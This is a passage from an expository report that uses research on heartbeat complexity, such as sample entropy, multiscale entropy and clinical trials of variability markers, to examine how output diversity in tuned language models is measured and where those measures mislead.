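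With patterns of length two and exact matching, the alternating series of digits has 72 matching pairs, all of which continue to match, so its sample entropy is 0. The other series has 32 matching pairs, of which 12 continue to match, so its sample entropy is 0.98. A very long run of fair coin flips would give about 0.69, so the 0.98 also shows how unreliable the estimate is for a series of only 20 values.

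The tolerance is a fraction of the standard deviation, so doubling the size of every fluctuation would not change the sample entropy. A difference in sample entropy between two people therefore cannot be due only to one person's heart rate swinging more widely.

Sample entropy replaced an older measure, approximate entropy, which Steven Pincus introduced in 1991. Earlier methods from chaos theory needed long recordings without noise, and even a little noise could drive their results to infinity. Pincus made the calculation practical by fixing the pattern length and the tolerance. But approximate entropy counts each pattern as a match for itself. This avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a pattern never recurs, but it makes such a pattern look perfectly predictable, because its only match is itself and therefore continues the same way. Short recordings contain many patterns that rarely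 or never recur, so approximate entropy makes them look too regular.

In *Physiological time-series analysis using approximate entropy and sample entropy*, Richman and Moorman (2000) reported that approximate entropy gave inconsistent results. They developed sample entropy, which leaves out the self-matches that approximate entropy counts. *Approximate Entropy (ApEn)*, a guide from PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, explains how to calculate approximate entropy but offers no software for it, partly because of the measure's weaknesses.

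Sample entropy has a serious limitation as a measure of complexity, because it is highest for pure randomness. Shuffling the intervals between a healthy heart's beats raises their sample entropy, even though it destroys all the order that the body's control systems gave them.

### White noise, 1/f noise and multiscale entropy

In *Multiscale Entropy Analysis of Complex Physiologic Time Series*, Costa, Goldberger and Peng (2002) traced the problem to the time scale of the measurement. Sample entropy measures only how predictable the next beat is. A series can be unpredictable from one beat to the next but have no structure over longer periods.

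Their solution, multiscale entropy, repeats the calculation on smoothed versions of the series. To smooth it at scale τ, researchers divide the intervals into consecutive windows of τ beats and replace each window with its average:

$$y_j^{(\tau)}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=(j-1)\tau+1}^{j\tau}x_i$$

Scale 1 is the original series. At scale 2, averaging pairs of intervals turns 0.80, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.82 into 0.82 and 0.80. Researchers calculate sample entropy at each scale, usually from 1 to 20, and plot the results as a curve. They set the tolerance from the standard deviation of the original series and keep it the same at every scale.

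Costa and colleagues first tried this on two kinds of artificial noise. In white noise, each value is independent of the others. In 1/f noise, the values are also random, but slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, so each value is related both to its neighbours and to values far in the past.

Averaging affects the two very differently. In white noise, high and low values within a window tend to cancel out. The standard deviation of the averages shrinks with the square root of the window length, so at scale 4 it is half its original size. As the tolerance stays the same, more and more of the averages match, and entropy falls. In 1/f noise, the slow fluctuations survive the averaging, so each window still differs from the next in ways that are hard to predict. A formula in Costa and colleagues' 2005 paper gives the expected values for white noise, and their calculation for 1/f noise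 gives 1.8 at every scale:

| Scale (values averaged) | Standard deviation of white noise, relative to scale 1 | Sample entropy of white noise | Sample entropy of 1/f noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

At scale 1, white noise has higher entropy than 1/f noise. Beyond about scale 4 the order reverses, because white noise contains new information only at the shortest scale. Costa and colleagues call one series more complex than another if its entropy is higher at most scales, so 1/f noise is more complex than white noise. By this standard, complexity means irregularity that persists across time scales. White noise still has an entropy of 1.0 at scale 20, so the method does not rate it as simple, as it would a metronome.

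Language models can show a similar mismatch between scales, as when a model varies the wording of a story but not its ending. Researchers cannot apply multiscale entropy directly, though, because words have no meaningful average and separate answers to the same prompt have no order in time.

### Healthy, failing and fibrillating hearts

The 2002 paper compared healthy people with patients who had heart failure or atrial fibrillation. Costa and colleagues extended the comparison in 2005 and described the groups in detail:

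| Group | People | Average age (range) | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 72 (35 men, 37 women) | 54.6 (20–78) | 24 hours |
| Heart failure | 43 (28 men, 15 women) | 55.5 (22–78) | 24 hours |
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | Not reported | 10 hours |

The healthy and heart failure groups were close in average age, so age alone is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Most of the heart failure patients were seriously affected, with 31 of the 43 in class III or between III and IV on a four-class scale of how much heart disease limits daily activity. The researchers removed recording errors and certain abnormal beats, then analysed series of 20,000 beats, which left 1,000 averages at scale 20.

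At scale 1, the results contradicted the hypothesis. Fibrillating hearts had the highest entropy, followed by failing hearts and then healthy ones. In the 2002 comparison, the healthy and heart failure groups had overlapped at this scale. A researcher who looked only at scale 1 would have concluded that disease makes the heartbeat more complex.

Smoothing the series changed the ranking. In healthy people, entropy rose over the first few scales and then levelled off. In atrial fibrillation it fell steadily, much as it does for white noise, and by scale 20 it was below the healthy level. The erratic beats had largely averaged out, leaving little structure over longer periods. In heart failure, entropy fell over the first three scales and then gradually rose, but stayed below the healthy level. The gap between healthy and failing hearts was widest at scale 5.

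The evidence is stronger for heart failure than for fibrillation. Healthy hearts had significantly higher entropy than failing ones at every scale above 2. Their difference from fibrillating hearts reached significance only around scale 20, at the far end of the range, and that comparison relied on nine fibrillation patients with shorter recordings. At that scale, the fibrillation and heart failure groups had the same entropy, although their heartbeats looked nothing alike. Telling these two groups apart requires the whole curve of entropy across scales.

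Costa and colleagues tested the effect of order by shuffling the intervals between one healthy person's heartbeats, which left their average and standard deviation unchanged. The curve for the shuffled series behaved like that of white noise, and the original was more complex by their measure. So the complexity they measured in the healthy heartbeat came from the order of the intervals.

Some features of the curves may have simpler explanations than lost control. Breathing raises and lowers the heart rate more in healthy people than in patients with heart failure. This regular rhythm makes the healthy series more predictable at short scales, and averaging over five beats, about one breath, removes most of it. Part of the rise in the healthy curve may therefore come from averaging out this rhythm.

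The fall at short scales in heart failure could come from the recording equipment. Most of the recorders took 128 readings a second, so they could time a beat only to within about 8 milliseconds. The resulting errors behave like a little added white noise, and they matter more in patients with heart failure, whose intervals generally vary less. If a patient's intervals had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the tolerance would be 6 milliseconds, less than one step of the recorder. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The timing errors mainly affect the short scales, so they do not easily explain why failing hearts also had lower entropy at longer ones.

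### Age, sleep and differences between individuals

To test the ageing part of the hypothesis, the 2002 paper compared 20 healthy young adults (average age 32) with 20 healthy older people (average age 69), with ten men and ten women in each group. The younger group had higher entropy at every scale. The difference was smallest at scale 1, the only scale earlier methods measured, and largest at scale 5.

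In 2005 Costa and colleagues asked whether the differences only reflected how active people were during the day. They divided the healthy volunteers into 27 younger and 45 older people and took two stretches of about five hours from each recording, one with the highest heart rate, to represent waking, and one with the lowest, to represent sleep. In both stretches, entropy at most scales was highest in the young, lower in the old and lowest in patients with heart failure, so daytime activity cannot explain the whole difference. During sleep, however, the young and old differed significantly only at scales below 5, which suggests that ageing mainly affects the faster control processes.

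The change from sleep to waking also differed between groups. In young people, entropy was higher during waking at scales above 7. It was higher during sleep in older people at scales below 16, and in patients with heart failure at every scale but the first. The researchers suggest that ordinary daytime demands may strain an older or ill person's reserves, much as prolonged stress would strain a young person's. In the heart failure group, the curve shifted up or down between day and night but kept nearly the same shape, which the researchers propose as a possible sign of reduced adaptability. This is a more direct sign than a single reading because it shows how the heart's behaviour changes with the situation, although the researchers did not control what the volunteers did.

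Groups can differ on average while many of their members still overlap. *Generalized Multiscale Entropy Analysis* (Costa and Goldberger, 2015) tested a version of the method that uses each window's variance instead of its average, to track how bursts of variability come and go. Each person's score was the sum of their entropies from scales 10 to 100. The average was 75.2 for 26 younger people, 39.0 for 46 older people and 20.9 for 43 patients with heart failure, and all the differences were highly significant. But the older people's scores had a standard deviation of 15.7, so a healthy older person one standard deviation below average would score about 23, almost the same as a typical patient. The score alone therefore could not reliably distinguish healthy older people from patients with heart failure.

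The recordings also came largely from the same people as in 2005, so this was not an independent confirmation of those results. All of the patients already had a diagnosis, so the results don't show whether low complexity can warn of illness before doctors know about it.

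## Physiology: when lost variability predicted illness and when it misled

To test whether low variability warns of illness, researchers have to measure it and then track what happens to the patients. Cardiologists began doing this years before Lipsitz and Goldberger proposed the loss-of-complexity hypothesis. In 1978 Wolf and colleagues examined one-minute recordings from heart attack patients who had just reached hospital. *Changes in Heart Rate Variability after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* recounts that patients whose heart rhythm varied more were less likely to die.

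### Deaths after a heart attack

Kleiger and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 1987, using the standard deviation of the intervals between normal heartbeats (SDNN). According to *Heart rate variability as a dual-use digital biomarker*, patients with an SDNN below 50 milliseconds after a heart attack had a significantly higher risk of dying than those above 100 milliseconds.

A follow-up paper, *Components of heart rate variability measured during healing* (1988), offers a possible explanation. The vagus nerve slows the heart and the sympathetic nerves speed it up. Low variability may indicate too little vagal activity or too much sympathetic activity, and either could make the heart more prone to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. On this account, low variability is a marker of the imbalance that causes death rather than a cause itself.

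Later studies confirmed the link. *Association of heart rate variability and inflammatory response* describes a study of 1,284 patients who had had a heart attack within the previous 28 days. An SDNN below 70 milliseconds predicted death from heart disease, even after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors. Patients who had both low variability and a heart that pumped out less than 35% of the blood in its main chamber at each beat had 6.7 times the risk of patients with higher variability and stronger hearts. In the Framingham Heart Study, which follows residents of a Massachusetts town, variability also helped to predict deaths among 736 people over four years, beyond what traditional risk factors predicted.

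The predictions are much weaker for individual patients. *Non-Gaussian heart rate as an independent predictor of mortality* (2008), a study of heart failure, rates the predictive power of the usual measures as "low or moderate at best".

### Urgent treatment after an injury

Army researchers have tried to use the complexity of the heartbeat to identify badly injured people whose pulse and blood pressure still look normal. In *Heart-Rate Complexity for Prediction of Prehospital Lifesaving Interventions in Trauma Patients*, Cancio, Batchinsky and colleagues (2008) analysed recordings of 192 patients on helicopter flights to hospitals in Texas. Fifty-four needed a lifesaving procedure before arrival, nearly always a breathing tube. Their heart rate and blood pressure did not differ significantly from those of the other patients, but their sample entropy, a measure of heartbeat complexity, was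 significantly lower, averaging 0.88 compared with 1.11.

The team then compared three ways of picking out the patients who needed a procedure. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen patient from the first group above one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Two complexity measures from the heartbeat | 0.76 |
| How well the patient moves in response to commands or pain | 0.80 |
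| Both together | 0.90 |

A medic's quick check of the patient's movements thus did slightly better than the heartbeat, but the heartbeat added information that the check had missed. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team fitted and scored the formulas on the same patients. Some recordings may also have come after the medics had put in the breathing tube, when sedatives or a ventilator could have altered the heartbeat. The method was also often unusable, and the team had to discard 182 of 374 recordings, most of them because of extra heartbeats.

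Cancio's group later studied 70 wounded adults at an American military hospital in Baghdad. *Hypothetical Control of Heart Rate Variability* (West and Turalska, 2019) reports that multiscale entropy was lower in the high-risk casualties than in the low-risk ones. This agrees with the helicopter study, but 70 patients are too few to establish how much the measure adds to an ordinary examination.

### A trial of the warning itself

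A marker can predict illness well and still be useless if doctors already have the information or can't act on it. Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011) tested usefulness directly in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, a study of 3,003 infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. Such infants often develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the early signs are easy to miss. In the hours or days before diagnosis, their heart rate may vary less than usual and briefly slow from time to time.

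A monitor calculated each infant's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours, relative to the average, from the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, their sample entropy and a measure of asymmetry that picks up brief slowdowns in heart rate. The researchers had developed the formula at one hospital and checked it at another before the trial. In the trial, they randomly assigned infants to have this risk displayed or hidden. Staff knew to examine an infant whose displayed risk rose, but the protocol did not require any particular action.

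| Outcome | Number displayed | Number hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| Deaths | 122 of 1,500 (8.1%) | 152 of 1,489 (10.2%) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 36 of 358 (10.0%) | 61 of 379 (16.1%) |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant (P = 0.08). The difference in deaths was barely significant (P = 0.04) and amounts to one life saved for every 48 infants monitored. Deaths were one of four secondary outcomes. If the display had no effect and the four outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one reaching P < 0.05 would be about 19%. Two of the researchers, including Moorman, a co-inventor of sample entropy, held shares in the company that made the monitor.

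The deaths after sepsis make a real benefit more plausible. About as many infants developed proven sepsis in each group, but fewer died of it when staff could see the number, as one would expect if they started treatment sooner. Staff in that group also drew about 10% more blood cultures. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, a later account from the same research programme, concludes that the monitor worked as intended. The trial report is more cautious, noting that the researchers could not measure whether diagnosis came earlier because nobody can know when an infection began.

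Even if the benefit is real, the trial doesn't show that making infants' heartbeats more variable would save lives, because nobody tried to do that. The display showed staff which infants to examine, and any lives saved were due to what the staff did next.

### Four questions about a marker

In other studies, low variability gave no warning, high variability was the bad sign, or an attempt to correct a marker did harm. They suggest four questions to ask about any marker based on variability:

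1. Does it capture the structure of the variation, or only the amount?
2. Against what reference, and under what demand, is a reading high or low?
3. Does it predict a later outcome better than simpler measures do?
4. Does changing the marker change the outcome?

### Structure and amount

Stein, Domitrovich and colleagues (2005), in *Sometimes higher heart rate variability is not better heart rate variability*, examined recordings of 290 people (average age 71) from a general study of older adults. They plotted the heartbeat hour by hour and judged each plot normal, borderline or abnormal. About a fifth of the 5,815 plots were abnormal, with erratic patterns that raised many of the standard measures of variability. Over seven years, 21.7% of the participants died, and those with more abnormal hours were more likely to die. People with markedly high beat-to-beat variability were also more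 likely to die, although their SDNN was no different from other people's. A doctor who relied on the amount of variability would have found nothing wrong with some of these people, or thought they were unusually healthy.

Conversely, the structure of variability can differ when the amount does not. *Reduced Physiological Complexity in Robust Elderly Adults with the APOE ε4 Allele* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2009) compared 15 healthy old people who carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease with 87 who did not. The SDNN was almost the same in both groups, at 72 and 70 milliseconds, but the summed multiscale entropy was significantly lower in carriers, at 24.6 compared with 28.9. The study compared people at only one time, so it does not show whether carriers with low scores later became ill.

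The evidence that structure helps to predict deaths is better. In 740 recordings from heart attack patients, Stein, Domitrovich and colleagues, in *Traditional and nonlinear heart rate variability are each independently associated with mortality*, found that each type of measure helped to predict deaths beyond what the other predicted. The time scale matters too. *Frequency domain measures of heart period variability and mortality after myocardial infarction* (1992) followed 715 patients for four years and found that weak slow fluctuations were more strongly associated with death than weak fast ones. But a more elaborate measure is not necessarily better. According to Washington University HRV Lab's *Non-linear HRV*, of the many measures of structure that researchers have studied, only a few have identified people at higher risk.

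Researchers also disagree about what happens to structure in heart failure. Costa and colleagues had found that it lowers complexity. Struzik, Kiyono and colleagues (2008), in *Increased heteroscedasticity of heart rate in fatal heart failure*, report the opposite, that both the fluctuations and their complexity increase, especially in patients at risk of death. (Heteroscedasticity means that the size of the fluctuations itself keeps changing, so that calm stretches alternate with violent ones.)

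West and Turalska defend the original hypothesis. Their own figures show how both sides can find support in the same kind of data:

| | Healthy | Milder heart failure | Severe heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDNN (milliseconds) | 122 | 109 | 86 |
| Index of extreme changes | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The index measures how much more often extreme changes occur than they would in a bell curve with the same spread. In severe heart failure, the intervals between heartbeats vary less overall, but a larger share of the variation comes from sudden jumps. West and Turalska propose that the heart's natural pacemaker normally suppresses the largest jumps and that severe disease removes this control. They count losing this control as a loss of complexity, even though the jumps make the heartbeat more variable in one sense.

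The position is coherent, but the control process is hypothetical, as they state in their paper's title. The defence also changes the meaning of complexity from a property of the recording to a property of the body behind it. If either meaning is allowed, almost any change in a sick person's heartbeat will confirm the hypothesis. Researchers avoid this problem when they choose a measure in advance and check it against deaths. The same applies to language models, because variety of wording, opinion and method can move in different directions after tuning, and anyone can find a loss by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

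### Reference and demand

Low variability is a bad sign in the heart attack studies, but ageing often increases variability in other parts of the body. Older people's reaction times, movements and scores on mental tests usually vary more from one attempt to the next. Sleimen-Malkoun and colleagues note that researchers widely regard this as a hallmark of ageing and commonly attribute it to noise in the nervous system. In recordings of brain activity, several studies found more complex signals in older people at rest, while another found signals that were more complex over short time scales but less complex over long ones.

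Vaillancourt and Newell argued in 2002 that ageing reduces people's ability to adjust the complexity of their behaviour to the task, so complexity can be too low or too high, depending on the task. *Performance, complexity and dynamics of force maintenance and modulation* tested this by asking young and older adults to control the force they exerted. In one task they had to hold the force steady at a target line, which leaves the body fairly free to show its own small fluctuations. In the other they had to make the force rise and fall in a smooth wave, which requires suppressing everything except a single rhythm.

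Older adults generally did worse. Their force was less complex than young people's in the steady task and more complex in the wave task, as Vaillancourt and Newell had predicted. A study using only one of the tasks would have missed that the direction of the change depends on the task. Morrison and Newell (2012), in *Aging, Neuromuscular Decline, and the Change in Physiological and Behavioral Complexity*, reach the same conclusion from studies of tremor and force in the arm and hand.

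Sometimes a weakness shows only after the body is strained. *Heart rate variability before and after myocardial infarction in conscious dogs* compared dogs that were susceptible to sudden cardiac death with dogs that were resistant. Before a heart attack, heart rate variability did not differ between the two groups, so a normal reading could not be used to predict how a dog would fare. Thirty days after one, variability measured over half an hour at rest correctly identified 88% of the susceptible dogs and 80% of the resistant ones.

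Stein, Domitrovich and Kleiger (2004), in *Including patients with diabetes mellitus or coronary artery bypass grafting*, also found that variability predicted death after a heart attack less well when the sample included people with diabetes or previous bypass surgery. Diabetes can damage the nerves that control the heart, so low variability in diabetic patients may have a different cause from the one that makes it dangerous in others.

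The language-model equivalents of the two force tasks would be an arithmetic problem with one right answer and a request for a story. A well-tuned model should give nearly identical answers to the first and varied answers to the second. Its average diversity over all prompts could look normal even if the model failed at both.

### Simpler explanations

Variability also depends on the average heart rate, partly for arithmetical reasons. Cardiologists measure the intervals between beats, and an interval in seconds is 60 divided by the heart rate. If someone's heart rate swings between 55 and 65 beats a minute, the intervals range from 923 to 1,091 milliseconds, a difference of 168. The same ten-beat swing around a rate of 100 gives intervals from 571 to 632 milliseconds, a difference of about 60, so the person with the faster heart appears far less variable.

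The effect is large enough to matter in practice. In *Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Influence on Heart Rate Variability Repeatability*, when a person's average heart rate changed by one beat a minute between two examinations, variability changed by an average of 16.5%. *Should heart rate variability be “corrected” for heart rate?* (de Geus, Gianaros and colleagues, 2018) points out that every routine measure of variability rises with the average interval between heartbeats, yet researchers usually interpret these measures without accounting for that interval.

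A fast heart rate is a bad sign in many patients, so some of the predictive power of low variability may come from heart rate, which anyone can measure with a watch. Sacha (2014), in *Interplay between heart rate and its variability*, considers it hard to tell which of the two matters. *Holter-Derived Mean Heart Rate as a Predictor of Short-Term Clinical Risk* reports a small study of patients hospitalized with acute heart failure. One patient with an average below 70 beats a minute died in hospital (4.8% of that group), compared with five of those above 100 (31.3%).

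Researchers can correct heart rate variability for heart rate, but it is not obvious that they should. Vagal activity both slows the heart and makes its rate more variable, so correcting for heart rate may also remove part of the signal they are looking for. Similarly, tuning can make a model both more accurate and less varied, so a comparison that holds accuracy constant may remove some of the effect of lost variety along with the confounding.

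### Treating the marker

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats, in which the lower chambers contract too early. These are a different marker from heart rate variability, but cardiologists' experience with them shows what can happen when a marker becomes a target. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and a plausible mechanism was that an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes both the link and the mechanism. Together they suggested that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

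The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the figures. The 1,498 patients compared had all had a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after patients had been in it for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent death from a disturbed heart rhythm, but the risk of such a death was 3.6 times as high in patients taking them.

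*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* explains that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors intended, but made disturbances of the heart's rhythm more likely to be fatal. A second trial, of moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

An earlier and much smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, had shown the same pattern. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 8% of the recorded patients on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, against 38% of those on placebo. The trial's investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against rhythm disturbances, but nine of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The recordings excluded patients who had died and covered only 24 patients on the drug and 34 on placebo, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the loss of the sickest patients.

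Extra heartbeats did identify patients at high risk, but the drugs suppressed them without repairing the damaged heart, and did harm of their own. A developer who sees a model's outputs narrowing could make a similar mistake by raising the temperature, which can make the answers more varied but cannot repair any damage done by training.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

The body regulates the heartbeat from moment to moment, so each interval between beats depends on earlier ones, and the order of the intervals carries much of the medical information. West and Turalska describe early work in which the distribution of beat-to-beat changes looked the same in healthy people and heart patients, and only the order of the changes told the two groups apart. A hundred answers to the same prompt are drawn separately from a model whose weights stay fixed, so their order is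 meaningless and only their distribution carries information.

Heartbeats and model answers also vary for different reasons. Under the loss-of-complexity hypothesis, the heartbeat's irregularity comes from the body's control processes, so losing it suggests that some of them have failed. A language model's answers vary because the sampling program draws at random, and setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all of that variety without changing the model. Tuning does change the probabilities the program draws from, so a fall in diversity at a fixed temperature is a real change in the model. But it isn't evidence that a regulating process has failed, because no such process produced the variety.

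A single long answer is a closer counterpart to a heartbeat recording because its token entropies form an ordered series. Researchers could apply sample entropy or multiscale entropy to that series, but no published study appears to have validated these or any other physiological measures of complexity on tuned language models. Validation would mean showing that the score predicts a model's later performance better than its accuracy or average token entropy does.

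Doctors can also compare a patient with healthy people of the same age. The obvious reference for a tuned model is its base model, but this is a flawed standard because some of the base model's variety consists of errors that developers want tuning to remove.

Doctors need markers because death may be years away and they cannot experiment freely on patients. Developers, by contrast, can copy a language model, train the copies differently and test each one the same day. If they want to know whether a model can solve a set of problems now, they can give it the problems. A marker based on diversity is therefore useful mainly when direct testing is slow or expensive, such as when developers want to know how much a model will gain from a long run of further training.

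## Measures of output diversity and their pitfalls

Different measures of output diversity can give opposite results. For instance, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that tuning made the Olmo 3 models' answers more alike in meaning but not in wording. Scores for the same model can also change with how an experimenter samples or formats its answers.

### From tokens to meanings

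Token entropy takes little extra compute to measure because the model already calculates the probabilities. But its average gives every token equal weight, even though some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose a 200-token story has an average entropy of 1 bit per token, and one token, with two equally likely options, determines whether the hero lives. If tuning makes the model always choose the same option for that token, every story ends the same way, but the average falls only from 1 to 0.995 bits. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety in both token predictions and complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

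A common measure for complete answers is the share of word sequences that are distinct. Researchers pool the answers to a prompt, list every run of *n* consecutive words and divide the number of different runs by the total. For example, a model might end a story with "It was a fire" in four answers and "It was a minor fire and they put it out" in a fifth. These endings contain 21 pairs of neighbouring words, of which 10 are different, so the score for pairs is 0.48.

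Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For *k* answers with embeddings **e**₁ to **e**ₖ, the average distance is

$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. The result depends on which differences the embedding model picks up.

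Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, measured logical contradiction instead. They used a model to compare every pair of replies in both directions and classify whether one contradicts the other, implies it or does neither. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score and each implication subtracts 1. Three replies give six comparisons, so two contradictions, one implication and three neutral pairs make a score of 1. This measure detects disagreement well, but a varied list of book recommendations, such as a novel, a cookbook and a history of Rome, could score zero because the books do not contradict each other.

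### Rewording and repeated structure

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity measures on sets of replies whose variety they had controlled. Workers first wrote five replies with different content, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, the varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Counting distinct word pairs gives the varied set a score of 1.00 and the rephrased set 0.93, although the rephrased replies all make the same point.

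Tevet and Berant also had a model write replies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The table gives the rank correlations of several measures with temperature and with the intended variety of meaning, for replies to online comments. The figures for contradiction come from Stasaski and Hearst. A perfect measure would have a correlation of 1 with temperature but about 0.87 with variety of meaning, because the meaning test had only two levels of variety.

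| Measure | Temperature | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction, counting neutral pairs as different | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Counts of word sequences tracked temperature better than human raters did, but they tracked meaning much less well. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. Embedding distance came close to the human ratings on meaning but was further behind on story endings, where it scored 0.77 and the human ratings scored 0.85.

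These replies and endings were short, and longer texts can share a structure that none of the measures detects. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Diversity in both collapsed even when the model had gone through training designed to preserve it. The paper criticizes earlier evaluations of such training for relying on wording and embeddings. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) likewise faults the usual measures for not specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. A measure taken at one level can mislead, as it did with heartbeats, where entropy at the shortest time scale ranked diseased hearts above healthy ones.

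### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure with a more intuitive scale. It gives the number of wholly different answers that would be as diverse as the sample. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a function that rates the similarity of any two answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones.
2. Put the ratings for all *n* answers into an *n*-by-*n* table and divide every entry by *n*.
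3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the sample divides among independent directions of variation. Then take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

With 16 identical answers, every entry in the divided table is 1/16. One eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. With 16 wholly dissimilar answers, the table has 1/16 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All 16 eigenvalues are 1/16, so the entropy is ln 16 and the score is 16. If the answers form two equal groups, identical within each group and wholly dissimilar between them, two eigenvalues are 1/2 and the others are 0, so the entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2.

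Average distance uses the same ratings but becomes less sensitive as variety grows:

| 16 answers | Average distance between pairs | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 identical, 1 different | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 2 groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 groups of 2 | 0.93 | 8 |
| All different | 1 | 16 |

Going from 8 kinds of answer to 16 doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance by only 0.07.

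Real answers are rarely identical or wholly dissimilar, so the Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity function. For the same 16 answers, the score is 7.1 if the function rates the similarity of every pair at 0.5, but 1.8 if it rates every pair at 0.9. If the function compares only wording, the score measures only variety in wording.

Researchers must also decide how much rare answers should count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes versions of the Vendi Score with an adjustable "order". For 15 identical answers and one that differs, the standard version (order 1) gives 1.26. Order 0.1 gives 1.86, close to a count of the two kinds of answer, while infinite order gives 1.07 because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order therefore suits a study of whether tuning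 has eliminated rare answers.

### Number and length of samples

Small samples usually make a model look less varied than it is. The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers sampled, so a model with 100 equally likely answers can score at most 16 on a sample of 16. Entropy calculated from samples also tends to be too low. Two flips of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an apparent entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

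Using more samples does not always make the Vendi Score converge. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) notes that researchers often use fewer than 10,000 samples because larger samples make the calculation slow. That is enough for the score to converge with some similarity functions, but the paper found that it did not converge with others, such as the Gaussian.

The share of answers that are distinct has the opposite bias. If a model has ten equally likely answers, about 65% of a sample of ten will be distinct, but only 10% of a sample of 100. The chance that two randomly drawn answers differ is 90% at either sample size, so pairwise measures are safer when sample sizes differ.

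Answer length also affects measured diversity. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the share of distinct words in a text drops as the text gets longer, because each further word is less likely to be new. If a program drew words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, the share would be about 95% for a text of 100 words, 63% for 1,000 words and 20% for 5,000. Tuning that only made answers longer would therefore make them appear less diverse.

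*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that diversity scores can't be meaningfully compared between texts of different lengths. For its own comparison, it cut every summary to the length of the shortest, a solution it calls crude. Another method is to divide the number of distinct sequences by the number expected in a text of that length. In a conference presentation on RLHF, Kirk and Mediratta list this adjusted count as their measure of diversity in form, alongside embeddings for topic and contradiction for logic.

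### Temperature and cutoffs

Sampling settings can greatly change measured diversity. In the earlier example of four words with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.24 bits at a temperature of 1, 0.05 bits at 0.7 and 1.15 bits at 2. An even split among the four words has an entropy of 2 bits at every temperature. Two researchers who sample at different temperatures could therefore report very different gaps between the same two models.

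Many experiments also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. With *p* at 0.9, the favoured word in the example becomes the only option and the entropy falls to zero, but an even split keeps all four words, so the cutoff exaggerates the difference between a narrow model and a varied one.

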